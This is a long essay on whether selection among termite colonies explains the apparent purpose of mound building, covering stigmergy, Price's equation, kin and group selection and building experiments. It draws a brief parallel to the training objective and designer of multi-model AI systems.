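# Selection among termite colonies as the source of purpose in mound building, and what plays that part in composite AI

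## Termite mounds and the question of where their purpose comes from

A termite mound is made of soil, saliva and excrement, which a colony piles up over its nest. *Macrotermes*, a genus of fungus-growing termites in Africa and southern Asia, builds some of the largest. *Cultural significance of termites in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that these mounds can be up to 5 metres high and 12 metres across. Shafts and channels inside the mound carry off stale air and help keep the nest at a steady temperature. The mound looks built for a purpose, but no termite has a mental picture of it or directs the work.

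One explanation is that termite mounds get their purpose from natural selection acting on whole colonies. This is contested, partly because selection of that kind needs special conditions and partly because some philosophers doubt that selection can give anything a purpose. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence systems that engineers build out of several models, each of which does part of a job.

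### The nest, the mound and the colony

Writers on termites often use "nest" and "mound" interchangeably. Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in their review, *Termite mound architecture and climate control*, using "mound" for the large part above ground and "nest" for the interior where the queen and the fungus live. In *Macrotermes* the nest lies underground. Oberst, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel*, describe its layout in the African species *Macrotermes michaelseni*. A royal chamber in the middle houses the queen, and around it are nurseries for the young and fungus combs, masses of plant matter on which the termites grow a fungus called *Termitomyces*. The fungus breaks down cellulose and lignin, the tough parts of plants, and the termites eat it.

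All of this uses up oxygen. A colony of about two million termites, weighing about 20 kilograms in total, needs roughly 240 litres of oxygen a day, according to an old estimate by the biologist Martin Lüscher that Karibi-Botoye and colleagues repeat. They also report that the large mounds of *Macrotermes jeanneli* release between 800 and 1,500 litres of carbon dioxide a day. The gas escapes through the tower. Hardly any termites live there, and its conduits are empty and several times wider than a termite.

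Ventilation happens in two steps. Air first travels from the nest, where the fungus and the brood are, up to the surface of the mound, and then gas crosses the outer wall. The sun drives the first step, according to the account that the 2025 review calls the most widely accepted and that direct measurements of airflow support. By day it warms the air in the channels just under the mound's surface, the warm air rises, and cooler air follows it up from the nest. At night the surface channels become colder than the nest and the current reverses. The second step needs no visible opening, because the wall is porous enough for gas to seep through. Not every species ventilates its mound this way. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature and correlates with species identities* compares two close relatives in southern Kenya: *M. michaelseni* builds closed mounds, while *M. subhyalinus*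 leaves wide shafts open at the top and base, and wind draws air through them.

The mound also evens out temperature. In the studies the review collects, nest temperature varied by no more than 4°C over a day, while the air outside varied by as much as 20°C.

A colony is a family with a sharp division of labour. The workers forage, tend the fungus and build, and the soldiers defend. Both are sterile, and the queen and king do nearly all the breeding. *Differential expression of some termite neuropeptides and insulin/IGF-related hormones* reports that queens of some termite species can lay more than 10,000 eggs a day. Some of the offspring grow wings. At the start of the rains they fly out, mate, shed their wings and try to found colonies of their own. Colonies of the South African species *Macrotermes natalensis* begin producing winged offspring five to seven years after founding. *Lifespan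 prolonging mechanisms and insulin upregulation without fat accumulation in long-lived reproductives* describes queens and kings taken from colonies at least twenty years old. *Diversity of Termite Breeding Systems* explains that most termite colonies begin with a single pair whose offspring make up the whole population.

A worker termite that builds well has no young to inherit its skill. Its winged brothers and sisters, which take no part in building the mound, pass on whatever part of that skill is heritable.

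### Building without a plan

Termites coordinate their work on a mound even though they cannot see the whole structure. In the 1950s the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that they do this through what he called stigmergy, in which each worker responds to traces that earlier work has left in the environment. For example, when a worker drops a pellet of wet soil on a flat floor, it creates a bump. Termites are more likely to drop soil on a bump than on a flat surface, so a second worker adds its pellet there. The larger bump is a stronger stimulus for the third worker, and after some hundreds of visits there is a pillar. The workers exchange no messages about the pillar, and the process would continue even if the first worker died, because each worker responds only to what has already been built.

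A worker therefore doesn't need a plan. To use one, it would have to know where it was in the mound and how far the work had progressed, whereas the surface in front of it already provides the information its next move depends on. Workers also don't need to remember how a wall used to look, even during long repairs. According to *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour*, a breach in a *Macrotermes* mound can set off repairs that go on for months or even years, far longer than any single worker lives.

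Stigmergy explains only part of how termites build mounds. Grassé himself also allowed for direct responses to the surroundings and for contact between nestmates. Oberst and colleagues suspect that vibrations, which termites use to communicate directly, play some part in construction too, but they concede that very little is known about how these factors combine to set a mound's size or the working properties of its parts. All of these factors are local, and none involves a termite knowing what the mound is for.

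### The termite castle and the Sagrada Família

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point famous with a pair of photographs. One shows an Australian termite mound. The other shows the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which has much the same spires and bulges. In an interview, Tufts Now's *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2020), he describes the mound as the work of millions of termites without a leader, and the church as a design from the top: Gaudí knew what he was doing and gave orders to subordinates, who gave orders to theirs. (Dennett's termite is the Australian cathedral termite, which grows no fungus. The contrast would be the same with *Macrotermes*.)

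Dennett says termites have "competence without comprehension", meaning that they do something well without understanding what it is for. Their mounds regulate temperature and gases, but the termites "don't know that", according to Tufts Now's *why are there minds* (2017). Dennett finds the same idea in the work of Darwin and Alan Turing. A Victorian critic complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) accepts this description but doesn't treat it as an objection. Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is, at a time when "computer" was still a job title for people who did know.

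The companion idea is the free-floating rationale, a reason that explains why a trait exists although no mind held that reason while the trait was taking shape. Dennett's best example is the sieve that the larva of the caddis fly makes to strain food out of running water, whose features resemble those of a lobster trap for much the same reasons. Somebody has had the reasons for the lobster trap's features in mind and could explain them, but the reasons for the sieve's features are in neither the larva's brain nor the process of selection that shaped it. Dennett (2018), in *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a short summary of his book on the evolution of minds, calls such reasons free-floating because no mind represents them until a biologist works them out.

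According to *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of the book, Dennett means that mounds have reasons behind them in the full sense. On his view, there are reasons for the shape in both photographs, and in both cases they influence what the builders do. Gaudí could also represent his reasons, reflect on them and improve them. The review expresses some doubt that Dennett has justified using the word "reason" this way, and describes his usage as "more of a recommendation" than the conclusion of an argument, which seems fair. Someone who prefers to keep "reason" for what goes on in minds can describe every fact about the termites in other words, but would still have to explain why the mound is so well suited to getting rid of carbon dioxide.

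The Gaudí side of the contrast is also less clear-cut than the photographs suggest. Dennett allows that centuries of trial and error may have shaped some features of the lobster trap. The psychologist Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, goes much further and argues that people credit human designers with far too much foresight. He cites the violin, where researchers who measured the sound-holes of 470 instruments found that the holes had changed gradually over several centuries. The pattern of change is consistent with small copying errors and a preference for the louder results, and it made the violin more powerful without anyone having planned its final form. The two photographs are therefore better seen as the ends of a range. Dennett treats comprehension as a matter of degree too, writing that the more competence a thing has, the less persuasive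 it sounds to insist that it comprehends nothing.

### What "what is it for?" asks

Suppose an aardvark tears a hole in a termite mound. Workers arrive with soil within minutes and eventually close the hole. Someone who asks what the soil is for may want to know any of three things.

Termite workers start building at a hole in their mound when conditions near it change, through a draught or a sudden shift in humidity or in the concentration of oxygen or carbon dioxide. This change is the cue for the worker's building rule, an inherited disposition to pick up or drop soil in response to a local cue. Experimenters can study what triggers the building without taking a view on its purpose.

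Or they may want to know why termites have that disposition at all, rather than a different one or none. The explanation has to lie in the history of termites, not in a draught this afternoon. The disposition could be a side-effect of something else, or an accident that persisted.

Or they may be asking by what standard a repair is good or a mound is well built. In a cold place, a dome with thick walls keeps in heat but also carbon dioxide, which can slow the termites' metabolism until the nest cools anyway. *Macrotermes bellicosus* builds smooth mounds with thick walls in the forest and ridged ones with thin walls in the savannah. An engineer who measured the heat loss and gas exchange of each still could not say which mound was better, because something other than those measurements has to determine how much warmth is worth losing for more fresh air.

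Dennett also divides "why?" into two questions, "how come?", which asks for a process, and "what for?", which asks for a reason. The New Savanna blog essay *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015) objects that the free-floating rationale is an "unhelpful reification", a way of speaking mistaken for a thing. Separating the history of the disposition from the standard for the mound weakens that objection somewhat. If the questions about both can be answered, there is no need to suppose that a rationale exists as something further.

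The thesis under examination is that colony-level selection explains both why termites build as they do and what makes a mound well built. Colony-level selection is natural selection that works through differences between whole colonies in how many daughter colonies they leave. On this view, termites have their building rules because past colonies whose workers followed those rules sent out more winged offspring that succeeded in founding colonies. A mound is well built if it does for its colony what earlier mounds did to help produce those daughter colonies, and warmth and fresh air count for as much as each contributed. The source of a system's purpose is whatever explains why the system is organised towards an outcome and also determines what counts as success. Selection does not explain what prompted a particular worker to act at a particular moment. The thesis could be false, since it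 depends on colonies having differed in heritable ways that affected how many daughter colonies they left.

### Systems composed of several models

A composite AI is a system of several AI models or services, called components, that together do what none does alone. Suppose a town council asks such a system for a report on flood risk. A coordinating model splits up the request. It has one model find rainfall records, a second write and run a program that estimates river levels, and a third draft the text. Then it checks the results, perhaps sends some of the work out again, and combines the pieces.

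A composite AI with a coordinating model looks closer to Gaudí than to the termites. In the 2020 interview, Dennett described traditional AI as having a controller at the top that parcels out tasks, a "traffic cop", and contrasted it with the brain, which has none. Programmers wrote the rules of those older controllers by hand, but a present-day coordinating model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its parameters. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training automatically adjusts them to raise a score, called the training objective. A language model first trains on text, where the score rewards good prediction of the next word. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make behaviour that scored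 well more likely.

The same questions arise as for the hole in the mound. A message from the coordinator triggered the drafting model. Why the model responds to such messages as it does and what would make the finished flood report good are separate questions. There are two obvious places to look for the answer.

One candidate for the part that selection plays among termite colonies is the training objective. It ranks results as better or worse, and it shaped the components' dispositions through many small adjustments, none of which required a component to know what the score was for. Dennett lists machine learning among "Darwinian (or Darwinesque)" inventions.

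The other is the person who designed the system. She chose the components, wrote the coordinator's instructions for dividing the work, and decided what the council would accept as a flood report. Unlike anything in the termites' history, she had the finished product in mind beforehand and could say why she wanted it.

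## How selection among colonies works

A trait usually becomes common because the animals that have it leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit it. Termite workers do not breed, yet selection among colonies can explain why termites build as they do only if it can change the workers' behaviour.

Darwin called sterile insects a special difficulty for his theory, one that at first seemed insuperable to him. He had to explain how workers became sterile, and also how they could keep evolving once they were sterile, which is the question that bears on mounds. He answered that the heritable tendencies behind a worker's behaviour can pass to later generations through its fertile relatives. He compared this with cattle breeding, where a breeder who finds that a slaughtered ox had good meat can get the same quality again by breeding from the ox's family. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the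 superorganism* (2009), identify this process as what biologists now call kin selection.

In a 1911 essay, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler treated the ant colony as an organism. Biologists credit him with the idea of the superorganism, an insect colony with permanent reproductive and worker castes that is regarded as one adapted individual. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes a passage in which Wheeler compared the queen with an egg and the castes with the tissues of a body. He could find no purpose in a colony except to maintain itself until it could produce other colonies like it. That is close to the thesis about termite mounds, but it was an analogy, and biologists could not use it to calculate how selection would affect a worker's behaviour.

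W. D. Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) defined inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effects on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, weighting each effect by relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more alike two animals are genetically than two random members of the population, and is normally one half between a parent and its offspring. A trait that reduces its bearer's offspring by *c* and gives a relative *b* extra offspring spreads if *rb* is greater than *c*, where *r* is their relatedness. A worker that is already sterile has no offspring to lose by building, so *c* is zero, and a building trait spreads if it gives the worker's fertile relatives any help at all.

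### Price's equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a more general way to describe selection. In its simplest form the equation he published in 1970 is:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)

Here *z* is the value of a heritable trait, and *w* is relative fitness, the number of offspring an individual leaves divided by the population average. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when individuals with a high *z* tend to have a high *w*, and negative when they tend to have a low *w*. It equals the average of the product of *w* and *z* across individuals, minus the product of their averages.

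A simple example has four termite queens, each treated as the only breeder in her colony until kings are added later. Two have a trait value of 0, meaning that their workers build no air shafts, and two have a value of 1, meaning that theirs do. The colonies without shafts have a relative fitness of 0.8, and those with shafts have 1.2. The products of fitness and trait value are 0, 0, 1.2 and 1.2, which average 0.6. The average fitness is 1 and the average trait value is 0.5, so the covariance between fitness and trait value is 0.6 minus 0.5, or 0.1. The average trait value therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one generation, even though the workers that build the shafts do not breed.

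The covariance also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait. In the example these are 0.25 and 0.4. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that this captures Darwin's basic argument: selection needs variation in a trait that goes along with differences in fitness. If all four queens had a value of 1, the variance would be zero and nothing would change, however useful the shafts were.

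Price's full equation has another term for systematic differences between parents and offspring. Leaving it out means assuming that daughters inherit their mothers' value on average. If the daughters of shaft-building queens had a value of only 0.5, the average would fall to 0.3, even though colonies with shafts still did better.

In 1972 Price extended the equation to populations that consist of groups. For colonies it becomes:

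change in the average of *z* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average of Cov(*w*, *z*) within colonies

*W* is a colony's average fitness, and *Z* is its average trait value. Cov(*W*, *Z*), the between-colony part, measures colony-level selection. The rest measures within-colony selection, which works through differences in reproduction among members of the same colony.

The two parts can oppose each other when every member of a colony can breed. For example, two equally large colonies might have 80% and 20% builders, with average relative fitness of 1.3 and 0.7 respectively. The first colony is 0.3 above the population average in both its share of builders and its fitness, and the second is 0.3 below in both. The between-colony part is therefore 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Without the within-colony part, the share of builders would rise from 50% to 59%.

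But building takes time and food, so a builder may leave fewer offspring than an idle nestmate. Suppose its relative fitness is lower by 0.2. The covariance within each colony is then −0.2 times the share of builders times the share of idlers, or −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032, and the overall share of builders still rises by 0.058. If building lowers relative fitness by 0.7 instead, the within-colony part becomes −0.112 and the share of builders falls by 0.022, even though the colony full of builders still does almost twice as well as the other. The share of builders falls whenever the reduction in fitness is more than about 0.56.

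This conflict cannot arise in the same way where one queen does all the breeding. There are then no differences in fitness between breeders within a colony, so the within-colony part is zero and only the 0.09 would remain.

### When a colony can be treated as a maximising agent

The second example also shows why colony-level selection isn't enough to make a colony look designed. With a building cost of 0.7, selection between colonies was as strong as before, but the population moved away from what was good for colonies. The evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen therefore distinguish group selection, which changes gene frequencies, from group adaptation, which consists of traits that selection has shaped to maximise the group's reproduction.

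Gardner and Grafen make the second notion exact with an optimisation program, a device borrowed from economics. It specifies the strategy an agent uses, all the strategies it could use, and an objective function that scores each one. A strategy is optimal if no other available strategy scores higher. When the agent is a social group, its strategy is its phenotype (all its observable characteristics, including how its members behave), and the score is the group's expected number of offspring. A termite colony's possible strategies would include building a thick-walled mound and building a thin-walled one.

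Writing down such a program does not show that any colony solves it, or that selection has anything to do with it. One could write one for a heap of sand. So the argument depends on proving links between the program and Price's equation, and Gardner and Grafen look for six. Their model treats all members of a group as interchangeable, however, and so leaves out castes. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, repeat the exercise for colonies with one breeding queen and sterile workers. ("Obligate eusociality" is the term for societies whose members commit early in life to an irreversible caste.)

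The table lists the six correspondences and the kinds of group for which they hold.

| Correspondence | Members are clones | Members differ but have equal breeding prospects | Members differ and compete | One breeding queen, sterile workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. If all groups are optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| II. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
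| III. If all groups are equally far from optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| IV. If all groups are equally far from optimal, some rare new variant would spread | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| V. If groups differ in how well they do, each gene changes in frequency by its covariance with group fitness | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds, but workers' genes respond only if workers and queen are related |
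| VI. If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, every group is optimal | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Several of these follow from the arithmetic of covariance. When every colony has the same fitness, the covariance of fitness with anything is zero, so nothing changes, whether the colonies are all excellent or all mediocre. But a better variant would spread among mediocre colonies, whereas no better variant exists if the colonies are optimal. So if nothing is changing and no new variant could spread, the colonies must be optimal. That last step allows a biologist to reason backwards, in a stable population, from what colonies do to what is good for them.

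Correspondence V needs more care than it seems to. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, describe a population in which only individuals carrying both versions of a gene, A and B, survive. Fitness varies greatly, but the frequencies of A and B don't change, because every survivor carries one of each. Grafen's earlier work dealt with such cases by asking whether any *possible* gene would change in frequency, including genes that no member of the population carries. Okasha and Paternotte show that the choice between actual and possible genes leads to two slightly different theories of adaptation, which differ on whether clones or groups with equal breeding prospects are the clearest case of an adapted group. They leave open which theory is better.

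Clonal groups satisfy all six conditions because their members are genetically identical, so selection cannot act within the group. In this respect, Gardner and Grafen find no mathematical difference between a clonal group and a single body. Within-group selection is also zero if every member has the same expected number of offspring, perhaps because a lottery decides who breeds. But suppose a better mound needs two new kinds of worker, one that thickens walls and one that widens shafts. When both are rare, they may not occur in the same colony. The population can therefore keep building mediocre mounds even though a better design is possible, so correspondences IV and VI fail.

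When members of a colony both differ and compete, none of the correspondences is guaranteed to hold. The two colonies above were in that situation. Colony fitness alone would have predicted more builders in the next generation, but there were fewer when building reduced the builders' own reproduction enough.

### Queens, workers and who controls the colony

Members of a real insect colony are not genetically identical, and chance does not decide which of them reproduce. Twyman and Gardner add a difference between castes in reproductive value, the probability that a gene picked at random from the distant future will trace back to a given class of individuals today. In their model, this value is 1 for queens and 0 for workers, so only the queen's genes count toward a colony's average genetic value, whatever the workers are like. All natural selection in the model is therefore between colonies.

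This leaves open whose genes shape the colony, and Twyman and Gardner consider three possibilities. Under queen control, the queen's genotype determines everything about the colony, including the workers' behaviour. All six correspondences hold, and this restates an old result, because the colony then amounts to a single organism with the workers as extensions of its body. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic and say that nobody should take it as a realistic picture of an insect society.

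Worker control is the more interesting case for mounds, because workers build them. In this case, colonies can differ in fitness because of their workers' genes without selection improving the building, a difficulty that the queen-control case hides. Suppose someone shuffled all the worker eggs among the colonies of a population before they hatched. Some colonies would by luck receive good builders and would send out more winged offspring. But their queens would be no more likely than other queens to carry the genes for good building, so the next generation would build no better.

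Twyman and Gardner express this by splitting the covariance into three factors: the slope of colony fitness on the workers' genetic value, the relatedness between queen and workers, and the variance among queens. The four queens from the earlier example can serve again. Their variance was 0.25. Suppose that worker genes control shaft-building and that the slope of fitness on those genes is 0.4. If workers were genetic copies of their queen, with a relatedness of 1, the average would rise by 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.1, as before. With the usual relatedness of one half between mother and offspring it rises by 0.05, and with unrelated workers by 0. Low relatedness slows the response, but any value above zero allows one. (A component of a composite AI that training leaves unchanged is in a position somewhat like that of the unrelated worker.)

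When control is shared, so that both genotypes matter, the queen's contribution can always respond to selection, and the workers' contribution responds on the same condition as before. All six correspondences hold in this case too. The equation thus has a term for the kinship Darwin invoked when he appealed to the family of the ox. Without kinship between the animals that work and the animals that breed, a colony's success has no hereditary consequences.

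Twyman and Gardner recover correspondence IV by changing the method. Gardner and Grafen introduced rare variant individuals into the population and asked whether they could spread. Twyman and Gardner introduce entire variant colonies, fully formed, as if they had migrated from somewhere else. This removes the problem of the wall-thickener and the shaft-widener never meeting, because they arrive together. The method is reasonable for asking whether selection would keep a better colony once one existed. It is less useful for explaining how a mound with many interdependent features came about, because it assumes the improved colony already exists.

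The paper acknowledges other limits. Societies in which one queen monopolises reproduction completely are rare, and its only examples are some stingless bees and some ants. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and ant colonies often have several queens. Either brings back selection within the colony, and then all six correspondences fail. The model has no sexes or age groups, and each generation dies before the next one starts. It also assumes that sterile castes already exist, so it does not address how they began. Biologists widely hold that sterile castes have arisen only in lineages where each female mated with a single male for life.

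Hardly any species meets the conditions that the proofs need, but Gardner and Grafen had already addressed a version of this problem. The usual theory of adaptation in individual organisms also rests on an assumption that no species meets perfectly, which is that genes get a fair share in sperm and eggs. Some genes get more than their share, but biologists still explain eyes and wings as adaptations of the animal, because such genes are exceptions and rarely have much to do with these traits. Gardner and Grafen suggest that a colony can likewise be treated as an adapted individual where within-colony selection has a negligible effect on the trait in question. They think this is valid for some species and clearly invalid for most. Honeybees are their example of a good candidate, because workers police one another's egg-laying, which removes almost all competition over reproduction.

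The comparison is helpful, but it turns an exact result into a judgement about quantities. For termites, that judgement depends on how often the conditions fail and whether those failures affect mound building.

### Do termites fit?

Termites fit this theory better in some ways than the ants and bees for which biologists developed most of it. Male ants, bees and wasps develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes. In a family with one mother and one father, this makes a worker more closely related to her sisters than to her brothers, so workers and queen can have conflicting interests over how many of each to raise. Gardner and Grafen cite this conflict as proof that a colony can have a sterile caste without being a superorganism. Twyman and Gardner's model avoids the conflict only by having no males, and they acknowledge that such conflicts can make colonies markedly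 worse adapted, even in traits the conflict is not about. Termites of both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, so a worker in a termite family with one mother and one father is equally related to its brothers and sisters, and the conflict lacks this genetic basis. Termite workers also cannot produce sons from unfertilised eggs.

Termites also have a king, whom the model leaves out, though the omission seems to matter little. If a queen and king stay together for life and breed only with each other, each of their offspring gets one gene set from her and one from him, so the two have exactly the same number of offspring. They may carry different genes, but their fitness is equal, so the within-colony covariance is zero. This is an instance of Gardner and Grafen's equal breeding prospects. A gene for a better building rule, whether it comes from the queen or the king, spreads through the colony's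 total output. Workers are related to each parent by one half, which also satisfies the condition on relatedness.

All of this depends on the colony being a simple family. Most termite colonies start out as one, but some don't stay that way. In some species, when a queen or king dies, offspring that have never left the nest develop into replacement reproductives. If several compete for the role, a gene that makes an individual more likely to become a replacement can spread within the colony even if it does the colony some harm. The building example applies here too, with a nestmate that prepares to breed in place of the idle one.

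Some colonies, even in *Macrotermes*, have several queens from the beginning. Suppose two unrelated queens, each with her own mate, share a nest and lay equally many eggs. Each worker is then related by one half to one queen and by zero to the other, so its average relatedness to the queens is one quarter. The workers' genes can still respond to selection, but about half as fast as in a simple family. If one queen lays more eggs than the other, fitness differs within the colony, and Twyman and Gardner's proofs no longer apply. The same is true when two neighbouring colonies fuse. Fusion also violates an older criterion. *Revising the Superorganism* reports that biologists treated colonies as individuals partly because colonies do not dissolve or merge once they have formed.

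None of these departures automatically ruins the case for mounds, which depends on the covariance between building and reproduction inside the colony. Two queens may lay very different numbers of eggs, but if their offspring place soil in the same way, the within-colony part is zero for building, though not for egg-laying. The case weakens if one family breeds more because it builds less. A sterile worker gains no offspring by building less, so any benefit would have to be indirect, for instance if its family put the saved effort into raising more of the worker's winged siblings. Workers would then have to tell their own family from the other one, or the families would have to keep apart inside the nest.

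The model also assumes that generations do not overlap, whereas a *Macrotermes* queen may live for twenty years and share the landscape with colonies that her daughters founded long ago. Twyman and Gardner expect this assumption to be fairly harmless, although differences in age between colonies could affect the conflicts inside them. A repaired wall has a different value for a young colony five years from producing its first winged offspring than for an old colony near its end. This makes the best strategy harder to define, but the measure is still the colony's reproduction.

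The simple termite family meets the central conditions rather well, but species in which replacement breeders, multiple queens or colony fusion are common meet them less well. To settle the matter for a given species, we would need to know what share of its colonies have more than one breeding pair and how unequally the pairs breed.

### Colonies, kin or genes

Many biologists accept everything in this account but object to the phrase "colony-level selection" because, they argue, kin selection explains the same facts without it. Gardner and Grafen hold that group selection and kin selection are exactly equivalent descriptions of one process, and Gardner derives both from Price's equation.

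In the two imaginary colonies, a typical builder lives in a colony that is 68% builders and a typical idler in one that is 32% builders. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within colonies, which measures how strongly an individual's trait predicts the traits of those around it. When building costs 0.2, a builder in the colony with 80% builders has a fitness of 1.26, against 0.54 for a builder in the other. Dividing the difference of 0.72 by the difference in the share of builders, 0.6, gives the benefit of living among builders, 1.2. Hamilton's formula *rb* − *c* then gives 0.36 × 1.2 − 0.2, or 0.232. Multiplying this by the variance of the trait in the whole population, 0.25, gives 0.058, the same rise as before. When building costs 0.7, the benefit is 1.7 and the final result is −0.022, again the same as before. Because the two descriptions give the same results, counting builders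 in the next generation cannot provide evidence for one over the other.

Gardner concludes that a debate of several decades was "largely over nothing", but not everyone agrees. In 2010 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that inclusive fitness explains less about insect societies than its supporters claim, and 137 biologists signed a reply saying that the three had misunderstood the theory. Nowak and his colleagues treated workers' properties as depending entirely on the queen's genes. Twyman and Gardner show that this case, queen control, is one of three, and the only one in which the relatedness of workers drops out of the equation. Relatedness can still matter where workers' own genes affect what they build.

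Gardner reports a different criticism, of Price's equation itself. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but tells nobody how to win. Gardner replies that this is just what a child learning the game needs to hear, because it defines winning. The equation likewise defines selection and doesn't predict where it will lead. This is a good defence of the equation, but if the equation is a definition, it can show only what one would have to measure, not that selection of any kind produced a termite mound.

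Richard Dawkins's objection is more basic, because he doubts that selection preserves either organisms or groups in the long run. Queens and colonies die, while copies of genes can last for millions of years. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he argued that a gene's effects can extend outside the body that carries it, as with a beaver's dam. On this view a mound is an effect of genes in many termites, and the genes that remain are those whose effects, including the mound, led to more copies of them. The colony is only one of the vehicles that carry genes. Dawkins described inclusive fitness as what an organism appears to maximise when gene survival is really being maximised, and remarked that a believer in group selection could say the same about a property of groups.

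Gardner and Grafen open their paper with that remark, and they can be read as taking it seriously in their theory. They agree that selection consists of changes in gene frequency, but they also ask which object, if any, has traits that all look designed for a single purpose. A gene for a building rule has no walls or shafts to be arranged well or badly, so a biologist has to look for design in the thing the genes affect. In a simple termite family, a gene that acts in sterile workers can leave more copies only if the colony produces more or better winged offspring. A biologist who follows the gene and one who follows the colony will therefore agree about which mound is better.

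When members of a colony compete, kin selection can explain traits that can't have evolved as adaptations of the colony. One example is policing, in which a honeybee worker eats an egg laid by another worker, often to the colony's benefit. Gardner and Grafen argue that policing is one of the conditions that make a colony capable of having adaptations, so it can't have evolved as one of them. Kin selection can explain it because the worker that eats the egg is usually helping to raise closer relatives. The same reasoning applies to lifelong pairing and the origin of sterile castes in termites. Colony-level selection may therefore explain the mound, but not the origin of the kind of colony that builds one. For most animal societies, Gardner and Grafen consider it safer to speak of adaptations of individuals, which maximise inclusive fitness whether or not members of the group compete.

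Kin selection applies more widely, but where the colony-level description is valid, it states directly what the parts of a mound have to contribute to. Calculating inclusive fitness for each of a million sterile workers would lead to the same standard, because each worker can pass on its genes only through the colony's reproductive output, but it would take much longer. The choice between the two is partly a matter of convenience, but the colony-level description also depends on an assumption that kin selection does not need. It assumes that selection on building within colonies is negligible, which could be false of a given species.

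Equivalence does not solve the problem of telling a group's own traits from by-products of its members' traits. The biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd of deer. A herd may run fast because each deer runs fast for its own sake, and the herd's speed is then a by-product. Okasha and Paternotte take up his distinction because a covariance between a group trait and group fitness does not by itself show which case holds. Groups with many sharp-eyed animals will do better than others, and the between-group part of Price's equation will be positive, even though eyesight has nothing to do with the group.

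Some biologists prefer a method called contextual analysis for this reason. It tests whether the group's trait affects an individual's fitness after controlling for the individual's own trait. The eyesight example doesn't count as group selection under this method. But Gardner and Grafen point out that the method can indicate group selection even when all groups have exactly the same fitness. Okasha and Paternotte show that it can nevertheless support a formal definition of group adaptation, so Price's between-group covariance isn't the only possible basis for one.

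A termite queen who lays more eggs will have more workers, and more workers may raise a taller mound. She will also produce more winged offspring, which can found daughter colonies. Mound height and the number of daughter colonies would then have a positive covariance whether or not height affected reproduction. To call the mound an adaptation of the colony, a biologist would need evidence that colonies left more daughter colonies because of what the mound did.

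## From building rules to colony success

Colony-level selection could have produced termite mounds only if the building rules that workers inherit help determine a colony's mound, colonies differ in those rules and pass the differences on to their daughter colonies, and the mound affects how many daughter colonies there are. Biologists know a good deal about how workers place soil, less about how building rules vary and are inherited, and surprisingly little about how much a better mound increases a colony's reproduction.

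### What makes a termite drop its soil

Grassé explained that pillars grow because a bump of fresh soil attracts more soil. For decades, most biologists thought this happened because workers mix a "cement pheromone" into the soil they put down, which prompts other workers to add theirs. Calovi, Bardunias and colleagues (2019) describe this as the traditional explanation in *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites*. Nobody had identified the chemical when they wrote, and they tested whether the shape of the ground could guide building instead.

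In Namibia, Calovi and colleagues printed a plastic surface with hollows, bumps and flat stretches and coated it with about 2 millimetres of damp soil from a mound under construction. They put 25 large workers of *Macrotermes michaelseni* on it and filmed them for up to an hour. A termite working in a hollow could be responding to its curvature, height or slope. The researchers therefore ran the experiment with the surface level, tilted at 45 degrees or upright, which changed the height and slope of every point but not its curvature. In 28 runs, with workers from three colonies, termites moved soil mainly in the hollows, whichever way the surface faced. Height and slope had no consistent effect. The workers also tended to gather in hollows before they started digging, but curvature predicted where soil moved better than it predicted where termites stood, so crowding can't be the whole explanation.

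Their method compared pictures from the start and end of each run. This shows that soil has moved, but not whether termites dug it out or dropped it, and they drop much of their soil right beside where they dig.

Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, separated building from digging by giving their termites loose pellets, so that the insects could build without digging. They used *Coptotermes gestroi*, a wood-eating termite from South-East Asia. In each of 16 runs, a group of termites, usually 50 workers and 5 soldiers, had a damp disc of red clay 5 centimetres across, with two clay pillars in the middle, each 6 millimetres high. The pellets were grey, so a computer could detect from photographs where termites had picked them up and dropped them. The researchers had heated the pellets to 100°C for an hour to destroy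 any chemical marks.

The termites picked up pellets roughly wherever they happened to be. They dropped them at the tips of the pillars and around the edge of the disc, although they spent little time in either place. Because a pillar's tip is both its highest and its most sharply curved point, Facchini and colleagues replaced the pillars with a low wall in 11 runs to separate the effects of height and curvature. The top of the wall was the same height throughout but curved most sharply at its ends, and the termites concentrated their pellets there in 7 of the 11 runs.

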